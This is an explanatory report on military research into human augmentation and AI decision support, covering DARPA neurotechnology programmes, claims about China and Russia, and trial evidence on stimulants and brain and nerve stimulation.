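# Military Interest in Human Augmentation and Artificial Intelligence, and the Risks of State Adoption

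## What are these technologies, and why do armed forces want them?

Human augmentation is the use of science and technology to improve human performance, temporarily or permanently. Armed forces have used stimulant drugs for this purpose since at least the 1930s, and they now study brain stimulation, brain–computer interfaces and gene editing. They are also buying artificial intelligence (AI), which increases the intelligence available to a headquarters or a weapon without changing anyone's body. The two technologies have separate histories and different kinds of evidence behind them, but military planners say they want both because unaided people are too slow for the wars they expect.

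### Augmentation, optimisation and enhancement

The definition comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), which British defence planners wrote with their German counterparts. It divides augmentation into optimisation, which brings a person up to the limit of human biology, and enhancement, which goes beyond that limit or adds an ability that humans lack, such as seeing in the dark. The category depends on the result, however crude or advanced the method. Laser eye surgery is permanent and fairly sophisticated, but it counts as optimisation because in most cases it only gives people the sight their biology allows. Binoculars count as enhancement, even though they are removable and have existed for some 200 years.

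The same device can therefore fall on either side of the line, depending on who uses it. The planners' example is a brain–computer interface that might offset the effects of a stroke in one user, help a layman with a particular task, and push a specialist past the normal human range. Better sleep schedules and personal diets also count as augmentation under this definition, though most people don't use the word that way. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, instead defines augmentation as improving soldiers beyond what they need to be healthy. To interpret a count of "augmented" soldiers, readers need to know which definition it uses.

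For enhancement, Davis, Dajee and Bhayana (2025), in *Augmentation Nation*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, use the four customary classes:

- Physical augmentation adds strength, mobility or endurance, as a powered exoskeleton does.
- Sensory augmentation widens or restores perception, for example with a display that lays information over the wearer's view.
- Cognitive augmentation improves alertness, processing speed or decision-making. The drug modafinil, which promotes wakefulness, is the usual example.
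- Biological augmentation alters the body's internal workings, for instance through gene therapy to improve a physical trait.

The boundaries between these classes are unclear. The brief lists cochlear implants as enhancement, though giving a deaf person some hearing does not exceed any human limit. It also lists AI decision-support systems as cognitive augmentation. These systems are worth distinguishing from drugs because they change only what appears on an officer's screen, while a drug changes the officer.

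### How neurotechnology works

Neurotechnology means tools that record, stimulate or connect to the nervous system. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, while functional magnetic resonance imaging infers brain activity from oxygen levels in the blood. Stimulation devices deliver energy to nerve tissue to change how it behaves. Deep brain stimulation uses implanted electrodes, and transcranial methods send electrical, magnetic or ultrasonic energy in from outside the head. Neuromodulation is the general term for changing nerve activity, and it also includes chemical methods such as stimulant tablets.

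A brain–computer interface (BCI) passes signals between the brain and a machine, in one direction or both. GAO's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a technology assessment from the audit office of the US Congress, describes systems that let people control computers, robots or other devices with brain signals. Electrodes record brain activity while the user attempts or imagines a movement, and software finds a pattern that triggers a command to a cursor, a robotic limb or a drone. New users must learn to produce signals that the system can recognise, and machine learning translates those signals into operations, according to an earlier GAO briefing. A two-way interface also sends information back to the brain, which could give the user of a robotic limb a sense of touch.

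The quality of a brain recording depends heavily on where the electrodes sit. Neurons produce faint currents, which weaken further as they cross the fluid around the brain, a tough membrane, the skull and the scalp. *Measuring motor intent for BCI control*, which compares scalp electrodes with electrodes in a blood vessel, notes that current also spreads as it travels through tissue, so every scalp electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many sources. The clinical review *Brain-computer interface* puts the resolution of scalp recording (EEG) at a few centimetres, while electrodes inside the cortex can pick out a single neuron. Scalp recordings also have a narrow bandwidth. Researchers who use them to detect movement generally rely on rhythms between 8 and 30 cycles per second, according to *Motor activity in gamma and high gamma bands recorded with a Stentrode*. Eye movements, body motion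 and electrical noise all disturb the signal. The wearer also needs help to set up the equipment each day, which is harder to manage on an infantry patrol than in a laboratory.

Invasive devices avoid most of these losses but have other drawbacks. Arrays inside the cortex resolve single neurons at intervals shorter than a millisecond, but according to *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding*, they injure tissue and cover little of the brain. A partially invasive method avoids open brain surgery by threading electrodes through a blood vessel on a stent, a small mesh tube. Current arrays of this kind record along about 25 millimetres of cortex. A paralysed patient may readily accept the drawbacks of an implant, but a healthy soldier would need an operation with no medical purpose to get the best signal. Mantellassi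 and Madziwa add that the brain's biology degrades components and signals, and that neuroscientists still only partly understand the brain.

### Frontier models, decision support and transformative systems

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, so a model stops being one as better models appear. A decision-support system is software that gathers information and proposes options, such as targets, to a human who decides. A frontier model may fill this role, but much simpler software has filled it before. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) recounts that SAGE, the computer network that coordinated American air defence from 1958, left the decisions to commanders.

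A transformative system is a technology, above all advanced AI, that can change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody can tell from a specification whether a technology is transformative, because that depends on how people and institutions use it. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. A system may be highly capable but poorly aligned, or the reverse.

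### The human as the weakest link

According to Mantellassi and Madziwa, the military argument starts with the growing amount of data from sensors, uncrewed vehicles and connected devices. Armed forces have to collect, interpret and act on this data at increasing speed, which leaves less time for each decision and increases the mental load on the person deciding. Commanders then rely on AI to coordinate the growing number of systems, and people work beside machines that run far faster than they do. Some analysts conclude that the human has become the least efficient element.

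One remedy is to improve the human with a drug, stimulation, or a BCI that replaces the joystick and keyboard. The other is to let the machine take over more of the work. An armed force can do both, for example by using a BCI to connect an operator to a swarm of drones.

AI is meant to help operators handle the flood of data, but AI-enabled equipment also produces some of that data. Software bought to reduce an operator's workload can therefore add to it. Some of the pressure on human decision-makers comes from the equipment their own side buys, and some comes from the enemy.

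The British and German planners see a paradox in war: humans "are central to its conduct but are also the weakest link". People get hungry, tired, scared and confused. The planners say technology is challenging the human role in data, complexity and speed. The complexity comes from new domains of conflict so entangled with the old ones that a small tactical event can have strategic consequences almost at once. Their example of speed is missiles that will fly near the Earth at a mile per second, too fast for people to make crucial decisions on their own.

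Yet the same study includes the best-known counter-example to the premise that the human's main defect is slowness. In 1983 a Soviet automated warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer who received the report, overrode it, and the planners credit him with averting a nuclear war. A device that only sped up his reactions would not have helped him judge that the machine was wrong. But this is a single incident, famous because it ended well, and it cannot show how often people who override a machine are right.

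The planners expect victory to go to whoever combines people and machines most effectively, and they call augmentation the missing part of that effort. They argue that people remain unrivalled in general intelligence, though they added "for now" in 2021, and AI has advanced a good deal since. They built scenarios out to 2050 and reasoned about them with expert advice, so the study is good evidence of how defence planners think but weak evidence of what augmentation will deliver. It also carries a disclaimer that it does not represent official policy. Its most practical advice is that armed forces should first learn to manage sleep, nutrition and hydration properly, which would cost little and raise few ethical problems.

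Besides speed, armed forces have a medical reason to fund neurotechnology, even if no healthy soldier ever uses it. It may help soldiers who have lost limbs or mobility, or who have brain injuries or post-traumatic stress disorder. GAO reports that BCIs have helped people with severe disabilities in clinical trials. But the UK Ministry of Defence expects advanced prosthetics, brain stimulators and drugs for trauma to prepare the way for enhancement. The technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, and observers may be unable to tell from a research programme's hardware which use its sponsors mainly intend.

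### From stimulants to intelligence amplification

The idea that the human body limits what machines can do is older than the computer. According to the medical review *Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use*, troops first took stimulants in combat in the Spanish Civil War. The practice became widespread in the Second World War, when German and Japanese forces issued methamphetamine under the names Pervitin and Philopon, and British and American forces issued amphetamine as Benzedrine. The German army wanted tank crews to advance without regular sleep, and had handed out more than 35 million Pervitin tablets by 1941.

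Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) moved more slowly. In August 1939 its director of operational requirements asked the medical service for "a harmless stimulant" that would let aircrews work for abnormally long periods without rest. But the RAF prohibited Benzedrine from September 1939 and approved it for operations only in November 1942, after laboratory and flight tests. Historians disagree about why the RAF approved it. Rasmussen (2011), in *Medical science and the military*, argues that the tests never gave solid grounds for approval and came too late to be decisive, and that British and American officers adopted the drug because they judged that it raised confidence, aggression and morale. Pugh (2016), in *The Royal Air Force, Bomber Command and the use of Benzedrine Sulphate*, replies that the RAF gathered evidence specific to flying, worried about the drug's effect on mood, and wanted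 it for the narrower purpose of keeping crews awake on long night raids. Both may be partly right, since Pugh gives a more detailed account of the RAF's policy process, while Rasmussen's claim also covers the Americans. Pugh also found tension between the official guidelines and what squadrons did.

Computers shifted attention from the body to the exchange between mind and machine. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, had advised on air defence research in the 1950s. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) hoped that human brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly" and think as no brain had thought before. He had recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time preparing to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and making figures comparable. He admitted that observing only himself was weak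 evidence, but it suggested that machines could take over the clerical work while people set goals, framed hypotheses and judged results. He also wanted people to handle very improbable situations that no programmer had foreseen, much like the one Petrov faced 23 years later.

Licklider illustrated the problem with a commander trying to direct a battle using a computer of the day. The commander formulates a question one day and spends the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate, then prints a sheet of numbers 20 feet long, but the battle is already over. Licklider wrote that it would be dangerous to count on having more than ten minutes for a critical decision. A missile flying at a mile per second covers 600 miles in that time. The planners of 2021 were describing a time pressure that their predecessors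 already knew.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He thought machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that it would be 1980 before they could do much thinking of military significance, and Licklider said the period of symbiosis before machines took over might last 10 years or 500. In 1962 he got the chance to work on symbiosis as the first director of the computing office at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). ARPA was the research arm of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the executive branch has called the Department of War since September 2025. As Kita shows, the office existed to improve military command and control. Licklider spent much of its money on time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, although the report that led to the office's founding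 had not mentioned it. *ARPANET* (2020), a history by the agency, now called DARPA, traces the internet back to his work there.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. The paper listed four ways in which technology might produce intelligence greater than human: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user becomes superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Most people thought only of the first. Vinge suspected that "intelligence amplification", his name for the approach that builds on human minds, would be much easier than pure AI because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He counted decision-support systems as a form of intelligence amplification, but complained that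 they were too much like oracles, giving answers when the user should also be guiding the program.

Vinge also claimed that the competitive advantage of every advance in automation, whether economic, military or artistic, is so compelling that banning such advances merely ensures "that someone else will get them first". He did not examine any actual ban. The RAF's reversal on Benzedrine seems to offer him a little support, since a service at war dropped its own prohibition within about three years. But the case fits his claim only partly, because the RAF's interest began before the German use of Pervitin in the summer of 1940 caught British attention. Its first motive was the fatigue of its own crews, and the German example came later.

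Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building artificial minds, but by the end of the paper he was no longer sure. He worried that amplified individuals might form a sinister elite, and that millions of years of evolution have made humans treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from nothing might be more benign than an amplified human one.

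## Which human augmentation programmes have armed forces run?

No public evidence shows that an armed force has fielded anything like the amplified individuals who worried Vinge. Defence ministries have mostly published think pieces about the middle of the century and accounts of experiments they paid for. The augmentations that soldiers routinely use are older and simpler, such as stimulants and night-vision goggles. The American record is the fullest, but the American effort may not be the largest, since other countries may publish less.

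### DARPA's programmes

DARPA funded its first neurotechnology programme in 1974. Codon's *DARPA Neurotechnology*, a history that two enthusiasts for the field wrote in about 2023, mentions an early silent typewriter that the user controlled through electrodes attached to muscles. The agency then largely lost interest until 1999, when it paid for experiments in which monkeys moved a cursor with brain signals. The two writers count at least 40 programmes since then and more than a billion dollars in grants, but many of their budget figures are estimates, and DARPA rarely discloses what came of a grant.

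Prosthetics received the largest sum. Human Assisted Neuro Devices, a programme that began around 2004, aimed to develop brain-controlled limbs for amputees, and Codon puts its budget at $150 million or more. Researchers with DARPA funding later built arms that volunteers could move with neural signals and that restored some sense of touch. But the best of these systems needed surgery, and in 2019 DARPA acknowledged that only volunteers with a medical need had used them. In 2014, US regulators approved a robotic arm from DARPA's wider prosthetics work, but its wearers control it mainly through muscle signals and movement sensors, without a brain implant.

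Restoring Active Memory (RAM) also started with injured troops. Doctors had diagnosed traumatic brain injury, which often damages memory, in more than 270,000 American service members since 2000. DARPA's *Restoring Active Memory Program Poised to Launch* (2014) announced maximum funding of $15 million for the University of California, Los Angeles, $22.5 million for the University of Pennsylvania and $2.5 million for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The universities would receive the full amount over four years only if they met technical milestones. The Pennsylvania team planned to work with patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. It would record their brain activity during memory games, find the patterns that accompany successful recall, and use stimulation to restore them. The end goal, according to DARPA's *RAM*, was a wireless, fully implantable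 device for clinical use.

RAM drew on an earlier programme, REMIND, which spent about $15 million on a memory implant for rats and monkeys. Its lead scientist told Codon that the money ran out before human trials and that Elon Musk then gave $1 million. DARPA (2018) reported the first successful human use of a system that supported memory with the patient's own neural codes. Researchers eventually tested the implant in more than 40 people with epilepsy.

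The technology never became a product. The team used an off-the-shelf machine and temporary electrodes that surgeons removed after two weeks, so the main advance was in the software. The company Kernel licensed some of the technology and dropped it after about a year. The Pennsylvania researchers founded their own company. Dong Song, an engineer on the project, told Codon that "once the tech matures, DARPA leaves".

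An offshoot called RAM Replay looked for non-invasive ways to help healthy people remember events and skills, and its teams had to test their methods on simulated military tasks. With it, the programme's purpose widened from treating injured soldiers to improving uninjured ones. DARPA has marked both efforts complete.

Targeted Neuroplasticity Training (TNT), which began in 2017, was for healthy trainees from the outset. DARPA's *TNT* explains that stimulating a nerve outside the brain at the right moment in training should release chemicals such as acetylcholine and dopamine, which strengthen connections between neurons. DARPA hoped to shorten courses in foreign languages, marksmanship, cryptography and intelligence analysis. It wanted people to learn 30 per cent faster by the end of four years, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA to Use Electrical Stimulation to Enhance Military Training*.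 There were eight team leaders. DARPA did not disclose the total value of the contracts, but one award, to the University of Florida, was worth up to $4.2 million. DARPA has marked TNT complete too, without stating on the programme's page whether any team reached the target.

### The attempt at a brain-reading headset

Of these programmes, Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) followed most directly from the argument that people are too slow for modern war. In DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019), the programme's manager, Al Emondi, described a headset that soldiers would wear for a mission, perhaps to direct a swarm of drones, and take off afterwards.

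According to DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology*, a device had to read from and write to 16 separate channels in 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue within 50 milliseconds. Each channel would cover less than a millimetre, far finer than scalp electrodes can resolve. DARPA chose six teams in May 2019, and they proposed different ways to get such precise signals through the skull.

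| Team | Reading from the brain | Writing to the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Battelle | Tiny particles near the neurons turn electrical signals into magnetic ones, which a device outside the head records | The same particles work in reverse |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Ultrasound guides light into and out of the brain | Interfering electrical fields stimulate chosen cells |
| Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory | Light measures minute changes in active tissue | Not part of the design |
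| PARC | Not part of the design | Ultrasound and magnetic fields together create local currents |
| Rice University | Scattered light reveals neural activity | Genetic changes make neurons respond to magnetic fields |
| Teledyne Scientific | Small sensors detect the magnetic fields that accompany neural activity | Focused ultrasound |

Four teams kept everything outside the body, while Battelle and Rice chose what DARPA called a "minutely invasive" approach. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program* explains that this rules out surgery but allows material that is swallowed, sniffed or injected. A headset that works only after an injection or a genetic change to the wearer's neurons is harder to compare with kit that a soldier takes off at the end of the day.

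DARPA planned human trials for the last phase of the four-year programme. Battelle (2020) announced in December that it had funding for the second of three phases. In 2023, Codon still listed N3 as running, with a budget of at least $125 million. DARPA has since marked it complete, but its programme page gives no outcome. A headset with that precision would be a major medical and military advance, and DARPA usually publicises such advances. Most likely, no team met the full target, although the agency could have reasons to keep a success quiet.

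The Codon article admires DARPA and calls many of these programmes wildly successful as science, but concludes that practically none has led to a technology in wide use among troops or veterans. It also argues that military need doesn't fully explain why the agency kept going, and partly credits a few people who were fascinated by the brain, gained influence and hired others like them. Eight managers led most of DARPA's neurotechnology programmes over 24 years. One of them, Justin Sanchez, started at least three programmes and then ran the agency's biology office from 2015 to 2019.

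### What the United States funds now

The US Army's *Cyborg Soldier 2050* (2019) is often mentioned alongside the DARPA programmes, but it is a think piece. A Pentagon study group considered which ways of joining soldiers to machines might be feasible by 2050 and settled on enhanced sight, enhanced hearing, a suit that controls muscles with light, and a two-way link between brain and machine. The group did not build or test any of them. *Beyond Cognitive Screening* (2026), by James Giordano, who also co-wrote the 2019 report, proposes a Pentagon-wide programme to protect and improve the mental performance of personnel, but the programme is not yet funded.

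The funded projects are more modest. Sternstein (2026), in *AI-powered military neurotech*, reports a $1.2 million Air Force study with the start-up Neurable, which already sells $500 headphones with EEG sensors in the fabric. The headphones alert wearers when their brain signals resemble those of someone losing focus. For the Air Force, Neurable will try other headsets, such as helmets, and compare brain signals with task performance, for example with and without sleep. The company expects to finish development within two years. Aptima (2025) has a contract sponsored by the US Defense Health Agency to develop a small wearable that uses near-infrared light to assess whether pilots are fit to fly. Both devices monitor the brain without stimulating it.

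Other money still goes to medicine. According to Sternstein's article, a Pentagon-backed consortium gave $2 million towards a prototype implant to restore sight. The Pentagon is also contributing $2.3 million to trials of BrainGate, an implant that turns intended speech into sound for people with the nerve disease ALS.

The Air Force Research Laboratory has studied non-invasive ways to enhance cognition since 2008, and its current trials use an approach similar to TNT's. *Optimizing Cognitive Performance in the Operational Environment with Neuromodulation* (McIntire, 2026) describes a handheld device that sends a pulsed current through the skin to the vagus nerve. Trainee air traffic controllers hold it to the left side of the neck for four minutes before class and again at lunch. A comparison group uses an identical-looking sham device that clicks and vibrates.

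The laboratory wants 40 people in each group on each of two courses, and has so far recruited 31 and 17 on one and 19 and 12 on the other. It has run similar studies with intelligence trainees and with students of Arabic at the military's language school. These trainees are on real courses, so the work is much closer to everyday military life than N3 was. But McIntire presents the work as research, and did not yet have enough instructor evaluations to judge whether the device improves the controllers' learning.

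Official priorities have meanwhile moved away from the field. A 2022 strategy memo listed human–machine interfaces among 14 critical technology areas (Department of Defense, 2022). In November 2025 the Pentagon cut the list to six, and human–machine interfaces are no longer a separate area. *Department of Defense Narrows R&D Priorities List* (McKenzie, 2025) attributes the cut to a wish for quicker results in fewer areas. The official account, *War Department narrows technology development focus to half dozen areas* (Lopez, 2025), lists directed energy, hypersonics and AI among the six.

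The work itself may survive. DefenseScoop and Breaking Defense both suggested that parts of it could continue under the new heading of applied AI, and the Pentagon told Breaking Defense that it would keep investing outside the list. Neurable's Air Force project became public two months after the cut. Still, if interfaces now come under applied AI, they will have to compete for attention with software that requires no wearable or implanted device.

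### Europe and NATO

The British–German study of 2021 is also a think piece, and the UK Ministry of Defence called it that on publication. The Bundeswehr's planning office had worked on it with Britain's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre since 2019, with help from Swedish and Finnish defence researchers. Neither government adopted it as policy, but it represents the view of the two offices, and the generals in charge of them signed the foreword. In it they wrote, without citing a source for either claim, that potential adversaries "are already developing human augmentation capabilities" and will not observe the same ethical and legal limits.

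The planners compared nine technologies and two supporting fields by their maturity, potential and the policy problems they raise. They concluded that armed forces could adopt some immediately, but the most transformative, genetics and brain interfaces, were still immature. They recommended research on sensors and on the analysis of biological data, because other augmentations depend on both. They also wanted allies to discuss augmentation early, because soldiers may find it harder to fight together if their governments permit different augmentations.

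They mainly criticised democracies that "wait and see" while the technology and the ethical debate develop, arguing that this would hand the initiative to adversaries. They wanted ethicists and the public to have an important say, but governments to decide how far augmentation should go. *MOD's Universal Soldier* (2021), a ministry blog post by Cyber and Specialist Operations Command that introduced the study to the public, also warned against being left behind. It cited France, whose defence minister had announced research on "enhanced soldiers" and remarked that not everyone shares French scruples. France's defence ethics committee had issued an opinion on the subject in 2020.

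British research looks much less dramatic than this language. *Cyborg Dawn?* (2023), by Drone Wars, a group that campaigns against armed drones, lists defence laboratory projects on personalised nutrition, gut bacteria and augmented reality. Davis and colleagues report that Britain also held a competition for augmentation prototypes in 2021, and they mention a French exoskeleton called Hercule and EU funding for augmented-reality helmets. *Military Human Augmentation* (2025), an article on Wavell Room, a British site for debate about defence, judges that augmentation is still some way off. It describes the evidence that exoskeletons are useful to soldiers as unconvincing so far, and the exoskeletons' need for power as a fundamental problem.

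NATO has mainly produced analysis and policy. Its science organisation covers biotechnology and human enhancement in its long-range technology forecasts, and in 2024 the alliance published a summary of its strategy on both, which includes principles for responsible use. A year later, Davis and colleagues were still urging NATO to start drafting ethical guidelines specific to augmentation. They either overlooked the strategy or thought its principles were too general to guide a commander.

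### The evidence on China and Russia

In an October 2025 brief, Davis and colleagues claim that China and Russia are moving faster because they tolerate experiments that American rules would delay or forbid. They warn of "ethical overmatch", meaning that a rival could gain a military lead this way.

Much of what the brief covers is not military. Its list of major government programmes includes civilian brain research in the United States and robotic suits for care work in Japan. It also rates 21 technologies, from exoskeletons, cochlear implants and modafinil to brain-to-brain communication and inheritable gene edits, on the nine-level readiness scale that engineers use. Levels 1 to 3 mean basic research, 4 to 6 a field prototype, and 7 to 9 a deployable system. A system at the top level is proven and on the market, so a hospital product can reach that level without any army having used it.

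The claim about China rests on only four works, cited across six notes: a US Army blog post, a piece in *Nature* about gene-edited babies, and two articles by Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military.

Kania's articles are the strongest sources. They support the statement that Chinese sources describe biotechnology as a strategic high ground, and that the army links biological research to its plans for "intelligentized" warfare. Such writing is good evidence of what officers and military scientists want, but it cannot show what their units have. The blog post is cited for the more specific claim that military and genomics institutes are pursuing gene editing, BCIs and brain monitoring for soldiers. The brief's forecast that China could lead the world in biological enhancement by 2030 also closely follows the post's title.

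The 2018 gene-editing case involved human embryos, not soldiers, and the Chinese government condemned the scientist responsible. Still, the case suggests that oversight of Chinese research was weak at the time.

Davis and colleagues write that people perceive China as "unencumbered by ethical concerns", citing a December 2020 editorial in Taiwan's *Taipei Times*. That same month John Ratcliffe, then the US director of national intelligence, asserted in the *Wall Street Journal* that China had tested its own soldiers in the hope of biologically enhancing them. He published no evidence with the claim, so outsiders cannot check it, though it may be true, since an intelligence chief sees material that the public doesn't.

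The spending figures are just as uncertain. The brief puts China's national brain science project at between $0.5 billion and $7 billion. The project is civilian, but China's policy of civil–military fusion encourages the army to look for uses for civilian results. The brief also lists augmentation research at the army's medical academy and at Tianjin University, and drug trials at military medical universities, but names no contract, drug or result for any of them. The notes on China cite no procurement record, which would be the best public evidence that the army had bought a device. The brief therefore documents Chinese interest and reports some experiments, but it does not establish that any augmented unit exists.

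Jared Genser, a lawyer who campaigns for legal protection of brain data, told Sternstein that China is one of the few countries with national principles on the ethical use of BCIs. He added that it may be the least likely to apply them.

The sources on Russia are weaker still. The brief cites a 2017 news story about President Putin's remarks as evidence of his interest in genetically modified soldiers, but he was predicting a danger. Davis and colleagues themselves infer that he may prefer global rules. They also suggest that Russian commanders in Ukraine might give troops drugs regardless of the long-term harm, but this is speculation, and the article they cite is about brain implants and the Pentagon. They attribute a statement about controlling combat equipment through neural signals to Russian military scientists, but it comes from an engineering review of miniature neurotechnology. They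 mention a reported Russian brain-chip project without citing a source. Russia's state doping of athletes is well established, but it is not evidence of a military programme.

The most concrete Russian example is the Ratnik-3, a combat suit with a powered exoskeleton that Russia revealed in 2018. The UK Ministry of Defence reported that the suit's battery lasted four hours and that its makers claimed to have tested it in combat. Davis and colleagues found the suit in Russia's armament plan but add that limited funding and sanctions have slowed it; looser ethical standards would not remove either obstacle.

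The claim that permissive ethical rules give a country an advantage is more plausible for some technologies than for others. Such rules could speed up work on implants, drugs and gene editing, where developers have to test risky interventions on people. They would do little for exoskeletons, which need better batteries, or for headsets like N3's, which have to pick up faint signals through the skull. Davis and colleagues blame much of the American delay on agencies that do not coordinate, and they cite N3 as proof that a programme can have ethical safeguards and still move quickly. N3 had independent ethical advisers, but it is weak evidence for either side because DARPA has not published the programme's outcome.

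## How much do the augmentations improve performance?

Stimulant drugs have the best evidence, and they mainly help people who have missed a night's sleep. Researchers have tested them against placebos on healthy military pilots, in simulators and in real aircraft. Trials of brain and nerve stimulation have produced conflicting results. Memory implants and the fastest brain–computer interfaces require surgery, so the evidence on them comes from patients.

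### Stimulants in tired pilots

*Short-Term Fatigue Management* (Caldwell, 2003) pooled five experiments on 34 qualified US Army helicopter pilots, seven of them women. Four experiments tested dextroamphetamine, a form of amphetamine, and one tested modafinil. Each pilot went through two long periods without sleep, one on the drug and one on a placebo, in random order. Neither the pilots nor the researchers knew which was which. The pilots took three doses, four hours apart, starting around midnight. They flew for an hour at 1 a.m., 5 a.m., 9 a.m., 1 p.m. and 5 p.m., while instruments recorded how far they strayed from their assigned heading, altitude and speed. A computer turned these errors into a score out of 100.

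On placebo, the pilots' flying deteriorated sharply after 1 a.m. and was worst around 9 a.m., but on the drugs it stayed at or above normal throughout. They also felt more energetic on the drugs, and their EEGs showed less of the slow activity that accompanies fatigue.

The effect was very consistent but not large. Average scores were 63.4 on the drugs and 61.8 on placebo. These averages include three flights before the first dose, when the two conditions did not differ, so the gap over the five sleep-deprived flights was about 2.6 points. For most measures on this scale, 20 points correspond to a doubling of the error, so the pilots' errors were very roughly 9 per cent larger on placebo. But short, dangerous lapses can have little effect on an average. A few pilots fell asleep or stopped paying attention during a manoeuvre, and someone had to rouse them.

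The pilots were not allowed caffeine during the experiments, so the results show that the drugs are better than nothing, but not that they are better than coffee, which most tired pilots could drink instead.

There was less early evidence for modafinil than for dextroamphetamine. *A double-blind, placebo-controlled investigation of the efficacy of modafinil* (2000) describes a simulator experiment with only six pilots. The drug helped on four of six manoeuvres, but the pilots often reported vertigo, nausea and dizziness. The simulator's motion and the total dose of 600 mg may each have contributed. A later trial, *Modafinil as a replacement for dextroamphetamine for sustaining alertness*, used half that dose with 18 pilots during real helicopter flights. Both drugs maintained alertness, judgement and situational awareness better than placebo during 40 hours without sleep.

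In a weaker, single-blind study by the Air Force Research Laboratory (2004), ten pilots of the F-117 attack aircraft took 100 mg of modafinil after 17, 22 and 27 hours without sleep. The drug improved their vigilance and tracking, but they still flew worse than when rested.

Modafinil may also make it harder for pilots to judge how well they are doing. In *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2025) tested 11 Belgian military student pilots, who stayed awake at home for one night on modafinil and another on placebo. On modafinil, they felt less sleepy and did better on a reaction-time test at 2 a.m. and 4 a.m. Some gained much more than others, and these differences were very stable. The students' ratings of their own performance loosely matched their reaction times on placebo, but did not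 match them on modafinil.

That fits earlier reports of overconfidence in the first hours after a dose. But modafinil may also have made the reaction times more alike, which alone would weaken the match. Eleven students are too few to settle the question, which matters for anyone deciding whether they are still fit to fly.

### Stimulants in rested people

The same drugs do little for people who have slept. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (2020) pooled 47 placebo-controlled studies of healthy adults who were not short of sleep. Modafinil improved cognitive performance by 0.12 standard deviations overall, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Methylphenidate, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit disorder, improved it by 0.21. Dextroamphetamine had no detectable effect, though only ten studies covered it.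 An earlier review, *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015), pooled 48 studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine with 1,409 participants and found small gains.

Most of these studies used simple tests of memory and attention. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a harder problem. Participants saw a set of items with different weights and values, and had to choose the most valuable combination that would fit in a knapsack. There is no easy shortcut to the best answer, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as items are added. Officers face similar problems when they load an aircraft or divide scarce ammunition between units.

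Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in separate sessions at least a week apart, and tried to find the best combination of items to put in a knapsack. They succeeded about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. But on the drugs they tried harder and achieved slightly less. They spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem with methylphenidate and about 19 seconds longer with dextroamphetamine, and they moved more items in and out of the knapsack on both. The increases on modafinil were too small to be statistically reliable.

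Participants searched less systematically on all three drugs, so each move added less value. Those who were more productive than average on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and the weaker participants tended to rise above it. If this holds for soldiers, giving a stimulant to a rested planning staff could do the most harm to its best planners. But the experiment did not include soldiers or tired people, and a tired planner might still gain more from staying awake than he lost by working less systematically.

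### Brain and nerve stimulation

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak, steady current between electrodes on the scalp. The Air Force Research Laboratory tested it as an alternative to caffeine (McIntire et al., 2014). Thirty people stayed awake for 30 hours. Ten received the current, ten chewed caffeine gum, and ten received sham versions of both. The tDCS group maintained vigilance better than the other two and reported less fatigue. With groups this small, a few unusual participants can greatly affect the result.

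Horvath and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of single tDCS sessions in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on cognition. Critics objected to how Horvath's team grouped and excluded studies. The review makes it look unlikely that tDCS generally improves cognition in healthy adults, but it does not refute the Air Force result, because it did not focus on people who had been awake all night.

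Trials of stimulating the vagus nerve through the skin of the neck conflict more directly. McIntire and colleagues reported in 2021 that 20 people who received it during 34 hours awake were more alert, did better on several tasks and felt less tired than 20 who received a sham. *Enhancing resilience in military personnel* (Ojanen, 2026) describes a later trial by Bottenheft and colleagues with 35 special forces operators. Lack of sleep made the operators worse at every task, but two two-minute doses of stimulation improved neither their cognitive scores nor their performance in a virtual-reality mission. Stronger stimulation may even have made them worse. The right dose might still work, but commanders considering the device should give more weight to the special forces trial because it is closer to military use.

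As part of DARPA's Targeted Neuroplasticity Training programme, Llanos and colleagues (2020) taught 36 rested English speakers to tell Mandarin tones apart while stimulating a branch of the vagus nerve at the ear. Learners improved when the stimulation coincided with the tones that were easier to learn, but not when it coincided with the harder ones. The result is encouraging but narrow, and falls far short of the 30 per cent faster learning that DARPA wanted.

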